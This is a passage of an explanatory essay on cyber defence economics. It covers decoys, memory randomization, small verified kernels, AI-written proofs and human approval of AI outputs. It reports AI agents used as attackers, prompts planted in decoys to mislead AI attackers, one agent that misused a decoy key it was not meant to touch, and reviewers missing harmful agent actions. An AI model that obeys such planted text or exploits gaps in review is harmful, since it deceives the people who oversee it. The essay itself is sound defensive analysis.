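Roh and colleagues tested such a case. Before the attack, AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's source code without being told about its known flaws. The agents planned false pages and credentials and listed the places where an attack seemed most likely. A router then monitored visitors' requests. Once a visitor interacted with a decoy, or sent something resembling an attack to one of the listed places, the router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application that contained a false secret.

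| Attacker and tasks | Real system compromised without the defense | Real system compromised with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 flaws | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 flaws | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new flaws | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. The router usually identified it within about half a minute, after five or six requests. Its exploits still worked on the isolated copy in 26 of the 51 valid runs. One flaw was enough to break in, but the attacker reached only the copy and not the real system.

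The decoys deserve only part of the credit, because the router identified the attacker from a decoy in 23 of those 51 runs and from an attack pattern in the other 28. Roh and colleagues didn't test simply blocking the same visitors. Blocking might have protected the real system as well, but it would also have shown the attackers that they needed to try another way, whereas deflection can mislead them. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs with decoys, which included some with a more elaborate version of the defense. Claude Opus 4.8 never did so in 80 runs, so other attackers may be harder to mislead.

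The experiment also made routing easy, because each attacker had a separate entrance. On the open internet, an attacker who changed address would count as a new visitor and could start again. A customer whom the router mistook for an attacker would remain on the false site. This never happened to the program that imitated ordinary visitors, but that program only followed links and didn't log in, search or upload anything.

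AI agents also weaken the assumption that legitimate users leave decoys alone. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debugging page anyway, used the false key it found there and lost access. Ghifiardi recommends responses that defenders can reverse, such as the 15-minute block in the experiment. If the parts company lets customers' AI agents place orders, it should probably use reversible responses too.

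Some defenders also put text in their decoys to confuse AI attackers. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that deceptive prompts reduced attack success by up to 91 percent in tests. This effect may not last, because developers increasingly train models to resist instructions hidden in what they read (*Say Shibboleth*, 2026).

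### Recognition, upkeep and misuse

Suppose a network has 50 real machines, ten of them weak, and 50 decoys. An intruder who tries machines in random order has a one in six chance of reaching a weak one before touching a decoy. If the intruder recognizes and skips nine in ten decoys, the chance rises to two in three. Decoys therefore lose most of their value when attackers can identify them, which is called fingerprinting.

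Attackers can recognize decoys in many ways. They can identify a low-interaction decoy when exploits that should work keep failing. In seven of Roh and colleagues' runs, an attacker who had broken into the copy could see internal names that distinguished it from the real system. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which an AI attacker correctly identified 97 percent of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed clues to look for, compared with 19 percent without them. Attackers can study open-source honeypots in advance, so unusual decoys should be harder to recognize.

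A more convincing decoy is also more dangerous. An intruder who takes over a working computer can use it to attack other machines, inside the company or elsewhere. The defender can block its outgoing connections, but an intruder who can't connect to anything may realize the computer is a decoy. Bridges and Mitchell (2025), in *SoK*, call the conflict between realism and operational risk a long-standing paradox in honeypot design. Language models seemed to offer a way to avoid this conflict, because a model can imitate a computer's replies without giving the intruder a computer to use.

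Britain's NCSC ran trials of decoys with 121 British organizations and 14 suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. The NCSC found that decoys can detect new threats and intruders already inside, but that their results are hard to measure and suppliers use inconsistent terms. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics as the key* describes the results so far as positive. Because good measures are still lacking, the trials give better evidence of the obstacles to using decoys than of how many attacks decoys stop.

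One of those obstacles is upkeep. The NCSC warns that badly configured decoys may miss threats, create a false sense of security or "create openings for attackers", as quoted in Briefly's *NCSC finds cyber deception tools work, if deployed right*. If the parts company replaces its payroll system and forgets the false passwords, the alarm may stop working without anybody noticing. *Cyber Deception in Practice* (2025) reports that most organizations prefer to keep their decoys secret, despite evidence that publicizing them can disrupt attackers. The Tularosa results suggest that organizations would lose little by admitting that they use decoys, as long as they don't reveal which machines are false.

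Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, thinks the deciding factor is how much attention defenders can spare. He hasn't seen a major security framework, contract or insurance policy that requires decoys, so they compete with measures that organizations must have. Official encouragement has increased. Starks (2026), in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*, reports that the US agency CISA issued its first guidance on decoys in September 2026. AI can also reduce the work of making them. In Roh and colleagues' experiment, planning a set of decoys typically took 7 to 16 minutes and cost little more than $2 per application. Somebody still has to respond to the alarms, so the parts company's two administrators would do better to start with one false password file than a false network.

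Decoys mainly weaken one of the dilemma's four premises, that failed attempts do the attacker no harm, because trying the wrong machine can end the intrusion. They also limit the attacker's freedom, since the defender decides where to put the false targets. Both effects depend on the attacker having to explore, so decoys don't stop a single-request attack like Heartbleed.

### Guessing a random memory layout

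Moving-target defense can make even a single-step attack less likely to succeed. Many exploits make a program jump to code at a particular memory address. Address-space randomization loads parts of the program at random addresses, so an exploit that worked on the attacker's copy will probably jump to the wrong place on the target and crash the program. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight describe it in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* as the most successful and widely deployed moving-target defense.

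The strength of address-space randomization depends on the number of possible layouts. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked a Linux web server on which the code they needed could be in any of 65,536 positions. Each wrong guess crashed a server process, but the server started a replacement with the same layout, so the attackers could rule out positions one by one. In ten trials, they took an average of 216 seconds to get in, ranging from 29 to 810 seconds.

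It seems natural to fix this by choosing a new layout after every guess, but the improvement is small. Let *N* be the number of equally likely layouts. If the layout stays fixed and the attacker never repeats a guess, the correct one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between, so the average number of guesses is

(1 + 2 + … + *N*)/*N* = (*N* + 1)/2.

With *N* = 65,536 possible layouts, an attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average if the layout stays fixed. If the defender redraws the layout after every guess, each guess succeeds with probability 1/*N* regardless of earlier guesses, and the average rises to 65,536. Redrawing therefore only doubles the work. At the speed of the 2004 attack, the average time would rise from three and a half minutes to about seven.

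| Guesses | Chance of success, fixed layout | Chance of success, redrawn after every guess |
|---|---|---|
| 6,554 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 32,768 | 50% | 39% |
| 65,536 | 100% | 63% |
| 196,608 | 100% | 95% |

Redrawing the random layout takes away only the attacker's knowledge of which layouts are wrong. Each failed guess rules out just one of 65,536 layouts, so that knowledge helps very little until the attacker has made thousands of guesses.

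Increasing the number of layouts helps much more. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers, which can address far more memory than the 32-bit machines then in common use, to have at least 40 bits available for randomization, or about a trillion layouts. At the speed of their attack, finding the right one would take about 115 years on average. But an attacker can reduce the number of possibilities by writing an exploit that tolerates small errors. If it works for 128 neighboring layouts at once, 65,536 possibilities shrink to 512, and the attacker needs only about 256 guesses.

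Randomization is also more valuable if the defender notices the crashes. Suppose each failed guess has a 1 percent chance of leading the defender to close the flaw. With 65,536 layouts, the attacker then succeeds only about 0.15 percent of the time, and redrawing the layout barely changes this figure.

Shacham and colleagues doubted that defenders could respond this way. An administrator would need more than 216 seconds to diagnose the problem, and a program that shut the server down after a crash would let anyone take the site offline. They cited an estimate from 2000 that Amazon lost about $180,000 for each hour offline. If the program reacted only after ten crashes in a minute, an attacker could make nine guesses a minute without triggering it, but this would lengthen the average attack to two and a half days. An administrator who reviews the server's crashes every morning would have a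 good chance of noticing more than 10,000 of them.

### Leaks and partial guesses

An attacker who can read the layout doesn't have to guess it. Simple forms of randomization move large blocks of code as a whole, so the distances within a block stay the same. The leaked address of one function therefore reveals where all the others in the block are. An attacker who combines a leak with a flaw that lets them overwrite memory, as Claude Mythos Preview did on Linux, needs one attempt instead of 32,768.

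Redrawing the layout makes a leaked address useless only if it happens before the attacker uses the address. Evans and colleagues point out that an attacker's program can build the exploit automatically, so the delay between the leak and the attack may be as short as two network round trips. If that delay is 50 milliseconds and the defender redraws the layout every 100 milliseconds, a redraw falls within the delay only half of the time, and an attacker who fails can try again. A daily redraw would be almost useless against such an attack, though it would help against someone who buys a leaked address a week later.

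Frequent changes help most when the attacker has to learn a secret piece by piece. Evans and colleagues consider a defense that scrambles a program's instructions with a secret key, so that code from an attacker who doesn't know the key turns into nonsense. A four-byte key has 4.3 billion possible values, but an attacker who can test each byte separately needs at most 256 guesses per byte, or 1,024 in all. Each time the key changes, the attacker has to start again from the first byte. The table applies their model at the speed of the 2004 attack, about 150 guesses a second.

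| Defender redraws the key | Guesses needed on average | Time at 150 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 514 | 3 seconds |
| After every 100 guesses | about 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| After every 50 guesses | about 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| After every 25 guesses | about 8.5 million | 16 hours |
| After every guess | about 4.3 billion | 11 months |

Redrawing the key only doubled the attacker's work when each guess was all or nothing. Here even a redraw after every 100 guesses multiplies the work by more than 200, because the attacker loses partial knowledge each time. Evans and colleagues still judge redraws after every 50 or 100 guesses ineffective, because the attack soon succeeds anyway. Some defenses can redraw faster. Evans and colleagues report a system that changed such keys every 100 milliseconds and slowed programs down by 14 percent on average. At 150 guesses a second, that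 would be a new key after every 15 guesses.

### Moving addresses and running variants

Defenders can also change a network's addresses. Attackers who identify a decoy can record its address and avoid it, but each change makes their records useless. It also interrupts connections that rely on the old addresses, including those of legitimate users. In *Effectiveness of IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Moving Target Defense*, Clark, Sun and Poovendran study when to reassign the addresses of real and decoy machines. In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell found settings in their model under which the defense makes the system less secure.

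Combining several kinds of randomization can help a great deal, but only if the attacker has to defeat them all at once. In an example from Evans and colleagues, the memory layout has 24 random bits, or about 17 million possibilities, and the attacker can test the instruction key one byte at a time, with 256 possibilities for each. If the attacker has to guess the layout and a key byte together, there are 17 million times 256 combinations, or about 4.3 billion. But if the attacker can find the layout first, finding the byte takes at most 256 more guesses, so the second defense adds practically nothing.

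Another approach is to run two variants of the same program on the same input and compare their behavior. One variant might use only memory addresses that begin with a 0 and the other only addresses that begin with a 1. An exploit that needs a particular address can't work on both, and the difference in their behavior reveals the attack. Because this defense doesn't depend on a secret, leaks and repeated guesses don't help the attacker. The main drawbacks are the extra computing and the difficulty of keeping the variants synchronized, since programs that do several things at once can behave differently for harmless reasons.

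This avoids the problem of shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson found in independently written programs. The two variants here contain the same mistakes, but their addresses differ by design, so the defender doesn't have to hope that their failures are independent. The guarantee covers only attacks that depend on an address.

These forms of randomization mainly weaken the premise that one flaw is enough. An attacker often needs a second flaw to learn the layout or must make many guesses, and the crashes from wrong guesses make failure riskier for the attacker. Randomization also makes practice on a private copy less useful, because the attacker can learn from it how an exploit works but not where things are on the target.

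Randomization doesn't help against attacks that don't depend on what the defender randomized. Evans and colleagues found that changing the layout more often gives no advantage in such cases. The "../" request for the parts company's password file, for example, works wherever the program is in memory, so both variants return the same passwords.

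## Making the part that must be flawless small

Decoys and randomization leave a system's flaws in place. Another approach is to accept that defenders have to close every flaw, but give them less to make flawless. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the problem with a ratio it calls coverage density, a defender's total resources divided by everything there is to defend. If the parts company's two administrators look after 100 systems, each system gets a fiftieth of an administrator. Hiring two more people would double that share, and so would retiring 50 systems. Ranking the systems by importance would only shift attention from some to others, and a neglected system may still connect to an important one.

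Programmers can do something similar inside a single program by giving attackers fewer places to send input, or by arranging the code so that a flaw in most parts of it does little harm.

### Fewer ways in

A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can send input to it or take data from it. In 2003 Michael Howard, who co-wrote *Writing Secure Code*, proposed a way to compare the attack surfaces of different versions of Windows. He listed features that attackers had often used, such as open network connections, services that start by default and files that anyone can change. He gave each feature a weight and added up the weights. The total is useful only for comparison, such as checking whether a new version exposes more than the last one. Windows Server 2003 scored lower than Windows 2000, partly because Microsoft had switched off more features by default.

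Howard's list applied only to Windows and depended on his choice of features. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University later developed a more general metric. It covers the methods that outsiders can call, the channels they can connect through and the stored data they can reach. Each item contributes

damage potential / effort needed to reach it,

and the metric gives separate totals for methods, channels and data. Suppose a method with full privileges has a damage potential of 5 and one with few privileges a 1, while the effort is 1 for a method open to everyone and 4 for one that only administrators can call. A fully privileged method open to everyone then adds 5 to the total, and a weak one behind the administrators' login adds 0.25. When Manadhata and Wing compared two file-transfer servers, one had the higher total for methods and the other for data, so neither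 was better in every respect.

Neither measure counts flaws. A server with one entry point and carelessly written code behind it may be easier to attack than one with ten and carefully written code. Attackers needed only one entry point to exploit Heartbleed.

### Less code to trust

The trusted computing base is the part of a system that must work correctly for the system's security rules to hold. The idea goes back to a 1972 study for the US Air Force by James P. Anderson (not Ross Anderson). He proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data. Programs must not be able to tamper with it or bypass it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. The security kernel that Schell wanted was a reference monitor.

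Saltzer and Schroeder made smallness the first of their design principles in 1975, under the name "economy of mechanism". They reasoned that ordinary use doesn't reveal an unwanted way into a system, because honest users never try it. Somebody has to look for it by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if the code is short. Similar reasoning supports their principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses everything that isn't explicitly permitted. A mistake in such a system usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains. If the system instead allows everything that isn't explicitly forbidden, a mistake lets in an attacker, who has no reason to report it. Another of their principles, least privilege, gives each program only the rights it needs for its job.

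A mail server shows how removing an entry point differs from removing trust. Sendmail, long the standard mail server on Unix computers, was one large program that ran with full administrative rights. Its debugging command let strangers run programs on the machine, and the Morris worm used that command to spread in 1988. Suppose the parts company runs a similar server with 50,000 lines of code. It could remove the debugging command, or it could split the server into separate processes. One process would receive mail from the internet and have permission only to queue it. Another, with 2,000 lines, would keep full rights so it could write to every employee's mailbox.

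| Version of the server | Ways in for a stranger | Code in which a flaw could give full control of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| One program | Incoming mail, debugging command | 50,000 lines |
| One program without the command | Incoming mail | Almost 50,000 lines |
| Separate processes, with the command | Incoming mail, debugging command | 2,000 lines |
| Separate processes without the command | Incoming mail | 2,000 lines |

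Removing the command closes one way in but leaves almost all of the code trusted. Splitting the server leaves every way in open, but an attacker who takes over the receiving process gets only its few rights and needs a second flaw to go further. The operating system remains trusted in every version.

Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail and divided it into separate processes, argued in 2007 that least privilege was a distraction. Limiting a program's rights reduces the damage from some flaws but rarely fixes them, and it doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of trusted code. His objection applies to the example, where an attacker who controls the receiving process can still read every incoming message. That process therefore belongs to the trusted computing base for the rule that strangers may not read the staff's mail. It is outside that base only for other rules, such as the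 one that protects the payroll. Splitting a program helps only with rules that the exposed process cannot break.

### Why a small core can still have flaws

Ross Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian shows how much the size of the code can matter. Anderson assumed a million bugs in the 35 million lines of Windows 2000. A core of 10,000 lines with the same density would have about 286 bugs. If both testers concentrate on that core, each bug takes about 286,000 hours to find instead of a billion. Paddy still finds one bug a year, but Brian now needs only ten days on average to find any given bug. If Brian fixes each bug as soon as he finds it, Paddy has about a 3 percent chance of ever finding one first.

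But real bugs differ in how hard they are to find, and testing tends to leave the hard ones. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, cite estimates of six faults per 1,000 lines on average and 0.5 to 1 in the best case. Suppose the density is 0.5 and the faults fall independently of one another. The chance that a program has none is then

exp(−0.0005 × number of lines).

| Lines of code | Expected faults | Chance of none |
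|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 26 million (Linux in 2018) | 13,000 | practically zero |

A program can have at most about 1,400 lines if it is to have an even chance of containing no faults. If only 1 percent of faults affect security, the 10,000-line core has a 95 percent chance of containing none of those, while Linux still has about 130. The share of faults that affect security is probably higher in the core of an operating system, since all of its code runs with full control of the machine.

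Experience suggests that even small cores have serious flaws. A microkernel is an operating system core reduced to the few functions that need full control of the hardware. File storage, networking and device drivers run outside it as separate processes. Commercial microkernels are typically tens of thousands of lines long. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that three of them, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, had critical vulnerabilities that attackers could have exploited.

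### What a proof adds

A test shows that a program behaves correctly on one input, while a formal proof can show that it meets a written specification on every input, including those no tester would think of. In a machine-checked proof, software called a proof checker verifies each step. Such a proof can establish the kind of negative requirement that Saltzer and Schroeder considered very hard to demonstrate, provided the specification expresses it.

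The first operating system core with a proof of this kind was seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines that Heiser helped to create. Its main proof shows that the source code, written in C, does what the specification requires. Further proofs show that the specification lets the kernel enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, so that one program can't read another's data, alter it or use up its memory without permission. Heiser's colleagues also checked that the machine code has the same meaning as the source code in the proofs. Without this step, a mistake in the compiler, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long, could have introduced a flaw into a correct program.

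If these proofs' assumptions hold, seL4 has no stack overflows, reads no memory outside its arrays and never crashes. Anyone who relies on seL4 can reason about it from the specification without reading the code. The main proof covers about 8,500 lines of C, runs to 200,000 lines and took 11 person-years. The often-quoted figure of 20 person-years includes work on tools that other projects could reuse.

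Effort on that scale was possible only because the kernel is small. According to Heiser, the work grows with the square of the specification's size. If lines of code are a fair guide to that size, proving 26 million lines correct would take about 100 million person-years. Dividing the code into 3,000 modules the size of seL4 might reduce this to about 34,000 person-years, but only if the modules hardly depended on each other, which Heiser considers highly optimistic. microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018) called verifying Linux "completely out of the question".

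### Outside the proof

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as its manual describes, but some memory chips don't. In an attack known as Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells so often that neighboring cells change their contents. An attacker who can do this may change data that the proofs treat as safe.

The description of the hardware also leaves out how long operations take, so the proof doesn't rule out leaks through timing. A program can sometimes infer another program's secret by timing its own work, for instance because the other program's activity has slowed down part of the memory. The proof also assumes that the startup code and a small amount of hand-written machine code are correct, and it covers only one processor core at a time. Heiser expected a proof for the version of seL4 that controls how programs share processor time to be finished in 2027.

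The specification may be wrong. Suppose the parts company has a proof that its payroll opens only to someone with a valid password. A thief who tricks a clerk into revealing a password gets in, and the proof is still correct. Nobody can prove that a specification contains everything people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. The seL4 team reduced this problem by proving properties such as confidentiality about the specification, but somebody had to decide that these were the right properties.

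Defenders who have a proof therefore no longer have to search 10,000 lines of C for flaws, but they do have to check the chip, the startup code and the specification, because the proof assumes that these are correct.

### How many Linux flaws would a small kernel stop?

Biggs and colleagues tried to estimate what a small trusted core would achieve. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017 and imagined an operating system that had all of Linux's functions but was built on a microkernel. For each flaw, they asked what an attacker could do to a hypothetical bug-free application that needed networking, stored files and a display. Two of the researchers classified each flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little documentation to classify.

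| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the threat to the application | 33 | 29% |
| Removes it if the kernel also has a proof | 12 | 11% |
| Limits the attacker to shutting down one service | 19 | 17% |
| Lets the attacker read or change some data, without full control | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One flaw in the first group was in a driver for wireless USB devices. On Linux, a malicious packet could overwrite the kernel's memory and perhaps take over the machine. On a microkernel, the driver would be a separate process with few rights, so the same packet would give the attacker control of little more than the driver. The design couldn't help with a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver, because that driver needs a connection through which an attacker could replace the software that runs before the kernel starts.

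The study's headline figure of 96 percent counts all the flaws that would no longer be critical, including the 43 that still let an attacker read or change data. A company whose customer database leaks through the file service is seriously harmed even if the intruder never controls the whole machine. The 40 percent of flaws that the verified design removes altogether are a better guide to what it prevents.

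That figure is a judgment about a system nobody had built. Heiser has a professional interest in seL4, and the study assumed that programmers would write applications to take full advantage of the design, for example by encrypting files before giving them to the file service. It also covered only existing Linux flaws, so it left out any new mistakes in the services that would replace parts of Linux. But some of those services could be much smaller than the code they replace. An Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. At 0.5 faults per 1,000 lines, the LionsOS driver has a 75 percent chance of having no faults, and the Linux driver has a 9 percent chance.

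### Attacks on protected drones

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested such designs against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. One test in 2015 used an unmanned helicopter whose software included seL4. The attackers started with access to the camera software and had six weeks to reach the flight controls. They failed, although attackers had taken over the helicopter's original software. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised it.

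These results contrast with the quick successes of Schell's tiger teams. The helicopter test also directly tests the premise that one flaw is enough, because the attackers started with the benefit of a successful break-in. But six weeks is short compared with the years a state might spend, and a contest at a conference attracts people with no military budget. The tests make it credible that a verified kernel can contain an intruder, but they don't show how much effort it would take to get past it.

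### Removing a whole class of flaws

Writing software in a language that rules out one kind of mistake is less demanding than full proof. Heartbleed and the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD were both memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't touch. C allows such mistakes, but memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent them through compiler rules and run-time checks. These languages are similar to the new compiler that Ross Anderson imagined as a single fix for many flaws, except that programmers have to write the code in a different language.

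Google adopted this approach for its phone operating system, Android. It left most of the old code in place and wrote more and more of the new code in memory-safe languages. Memory-safety flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. By November 2025, Google reported a share below 20 percent. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the smaller share doesn't just reflect an increase in other flaws. This worked without a complete rewrite because new code contains a disproportionate number of the flaws.

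Google also found about 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code. Google may use the languages for different parts of the system, and people have had longer to search the older code, but these differences could hardly explain a factor of 1,000.

Rust still leaves some code to trust, because programmers can mark a passage as "unsafe" and do things there that the compiler can't check. Google caught one memory-safety flaw in such a passage shortly before release. Memory safety also doesn't stop the "../" request, since a Rust program can send the wrong file without a memory error.

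### Proofs for 123 libraries

Both seL4 and Android's Rust code required programmers to write new software with security in mind. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that AI could produce proofs about existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

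The project started from small test programs that developers already used for fuzzing these libraries. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take 38 billion years. Claude instead wrote proofs that no input under 64 megabytes could make the program crash, misuse memory or fail one of its internal checks. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and the work took a few weeks.

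OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, or 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. No team of people would write that much by hand. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library. A failed proof attempt can be useful because it may point to a real bug.

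The guarantee is much narrower than seL4's. It covers only the test programs and the parts of the libraries they use, so the rest of a library may have flaws. The proofs apply to a RISC-V processor, which is far less common in servers and desktop computers than x86, and to a simplified version of Linux. They don't cover programs that do several things at once or that load shared code while running. Most importantly, they show that a program doesn't crash or misuse memory, not that it gives the right answer. A proof like this could rule out Heartbleed if the test program used the heartbeat code, but it couldn't rule out a bug that makes a server send a stranger the password file without crashing or misusing memory.

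Other work is extending these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86 processors. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that an implementation of zlib, a data compression method, follows its published standard. This proof of correct results was possible because a precise standard already existed.

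Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. The developers then ran 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and ordinary Python. The results matched in 99.95 percent of cases, and known edge cases caused all of the roughly 850 mismatches. The proof couldn't have revealed these mismatches, because it showed only that the interpreter followed the formal description, not that it behaved like ordinary Python.

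### What remains to be trusted

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that AI is well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects every invalid step, so a model that makes a mistake only has to try again. The checker is itself a small trusted core. Nobody has to read the 180 million lines if the checker is sound and the people who rely on the proof understand the statement it proves.

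In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) thinks the hard part is understanding the statement that was proved. A bug report shows that one bad case exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the example. A proof covers all cases, so a mistake in the description of the processor, the description of Linux or the specification can invalidate all of it. Proving properties of the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler, but Keles thinks the list of things to trust is still huge. He wants people to say which properties of the software somebody has proved, instead of calling it "formally verified".

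Keles adds that readers used to have good reason to assume the properties proved about a verified system were meaningful, because the work took years, other researchers reviewed it, and the authors' reputations depended on it. A proof that an AI produces in an afternoon comes with no such assurance. The parts company might buy a web server advertised as verified and not learn until after a break-in that the proof covered only crashes.

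Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. They give the example of an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a software package formally and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but note that such a run doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct.

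This difficulty is much smaller for some properties than for others. "Never read memory outside your own data" means the same for every program, so experts can write the statement once, examine it carefully and reuse it for thousands of libraries. The meaning of "Only the right people may see the payroll" depends on the company, so somebody there has to work it out. AI-written proofs are therefore most promising against the flaws that memory-safe languages also remove, and they don't require rewriting the old code.

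### Would platform owners want a small core?

Ross Anderson was skeptical of small trusted cores for economic reasons. An operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it and more developers write applications for it, so its owner has to attract both quickly. Anderson argued that under these conditions it was rational to ship early and fix the product by the third version, and that strict security would drive developers away. Windows NT had access controls, but they were largely irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator rights.

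Events since then fit his argument fairly well. Linux had about 26 million lines in 2018, and Heiser cites a count of 40 million in 2025. The family of microkernels that includes seL4 grew only from 6,000 to 9,000 lines in 20 years, but it has far fewer users than Linux. Heiser admits that seL4 is hard to use because it comes without a file system, networking or drivers. He also admits that most successful products built on it involved its creators or several graduates of their university. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in mass-produced cars since 2024. A carmaker controls most of the software in its cars, so it has less need than Microsoft to please outside developers.

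Proofs about existing programs avoid part of this objection. A library's maintainers can adopt a fix and a proof without changing how other programs use the library, so application developers don't have to do anything. A platform owner could keep adding features and have an AI prove the new code free of memory errors. If the effort still grows with the square of a program's size, large kernels will remain impractical to verify for longer than small libraries, but computing time is much cheaper than the person-years it would replace.

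The objection is still strong for isolation. Moving drivers and file storage out of the Linux kernel would require developers to redesign the system and application programmers to stop trusting services they now take for granted. AI could do much of this work too, but somebody would still have to decide that security was worth the disruption.

Cheap proofs also don't change who bears the losses when security fails. Anderson compared countries' rules on disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, and banks protected their systems well. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer, and banks grew careless, although British banks spent more on security than American ones. A software company that bears none of its customers' losses gains little from even a cheap proof unless buyers demand one. Buyers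 can do so sensibly only if they can tell a proof that the payroll is safe from a proof that the payroll software won't crash.

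## Which version applies when a person approves an AI system's work

A proof can replace human judgment only where somebody can state exactly what the work has to do. Nobody can do that for much of what AI systems produce, such as a market report or a redesigned web page, so a person, called the approver, looks at the output and decides whether to accept it. A slip is a harmful output that the approver accepts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, 74 percent of which rely mainly on human evaluation.

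### One flaw to reject, every flaw to approve

An approver can reject an output after finding a single disqualifying flaw. Suppose an AI agent at the parts company writes a change to the web server's code, and an administrator notices that the new version sends visitors any file they name. The administrator can send the change back without reading the rest, and so is in the attacker's easy position in the defender's dilemma. To approve the change safely, the administrator has to rule out every harmful flaw, which is the defender's position.

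While reading the change, the administrator can't tell which position applies. If the change is harmful, finding one problem is enough to end the search. If the administrator finds nothing, the change may be sound, or they may have missed a problem.

The easy position helps the approver more when a bad output has more signs that something is wrong. If the approver notices each sign 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of missing all *n* signs is 0.8ⁿ. That is 11 percent for ten signs, 51 percent for three and 80 percent for one. A clumsy forged invoice may have ten signs, while a code change that omits one check may have only one. If haste lowers the chance of noticing each sign to 10 percent, even an output with ten signs gets through 35 percent of the time.

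The approver also has to recognize a sign as a reason to refuse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labeled 125 actions by AI agents as risky or not and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and the approver catches 90 percent of the harmful ones. On average there are ten harmful outputs, nine catches and one slip. The chance of at least one slip is

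1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 63 percent,

and the chance of at least one catch is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.9)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 99.99 percent.

The defender's dilemma and the intruder's dilemma (the reply that an intruder has to hide every trace) therefore both hold for the same numbers. The approver will probably let something harmful through, and the system will almost certainly reveal that it produces harmful outputs.

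The chance that at least one harmful output gets past the approver depends on what happens after the approver catches one. If the catch affects only that output, the chance stays at 63 percent. If the first catch stops the system and somebody removes the cause, a harmful output can get through only before that catch, so the approver would have to miss the first one, which has a 10 percent chance.

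Most organizations are probably somewhere in between. Let *r* be the chance that a catch ends the problem. Each harmful output is then like an attacker's attempt that succeeds 10 percent of the time and, if it fails, leads to the attacker's removal with probability *r*. Over an unlimited run, the formula for repeated attempts with a risk of being stopped gives a chance of a slip of

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*r*).

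| Chance that a catch ends the problem | Chance of a slip, unlimited run | Chance of a slip in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 63% |
| 10% | 53% | 45% |
| 50% | 18% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The example assumes that the harm from a slip is the same whenever it happens, that a catch can end the problem, that the approver has the same chance with every flaw, and that nothing makes harmful outputs better at getting through. Whether the defender's dilemma applies to a real case therefore depends on four questions:

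1. Can one slip do irreversible harm?
2. Does a catch lead to a stop and a search of past work?
3. Are the approver's misses independent, or does a gap in ability hide a whole class of flaws?
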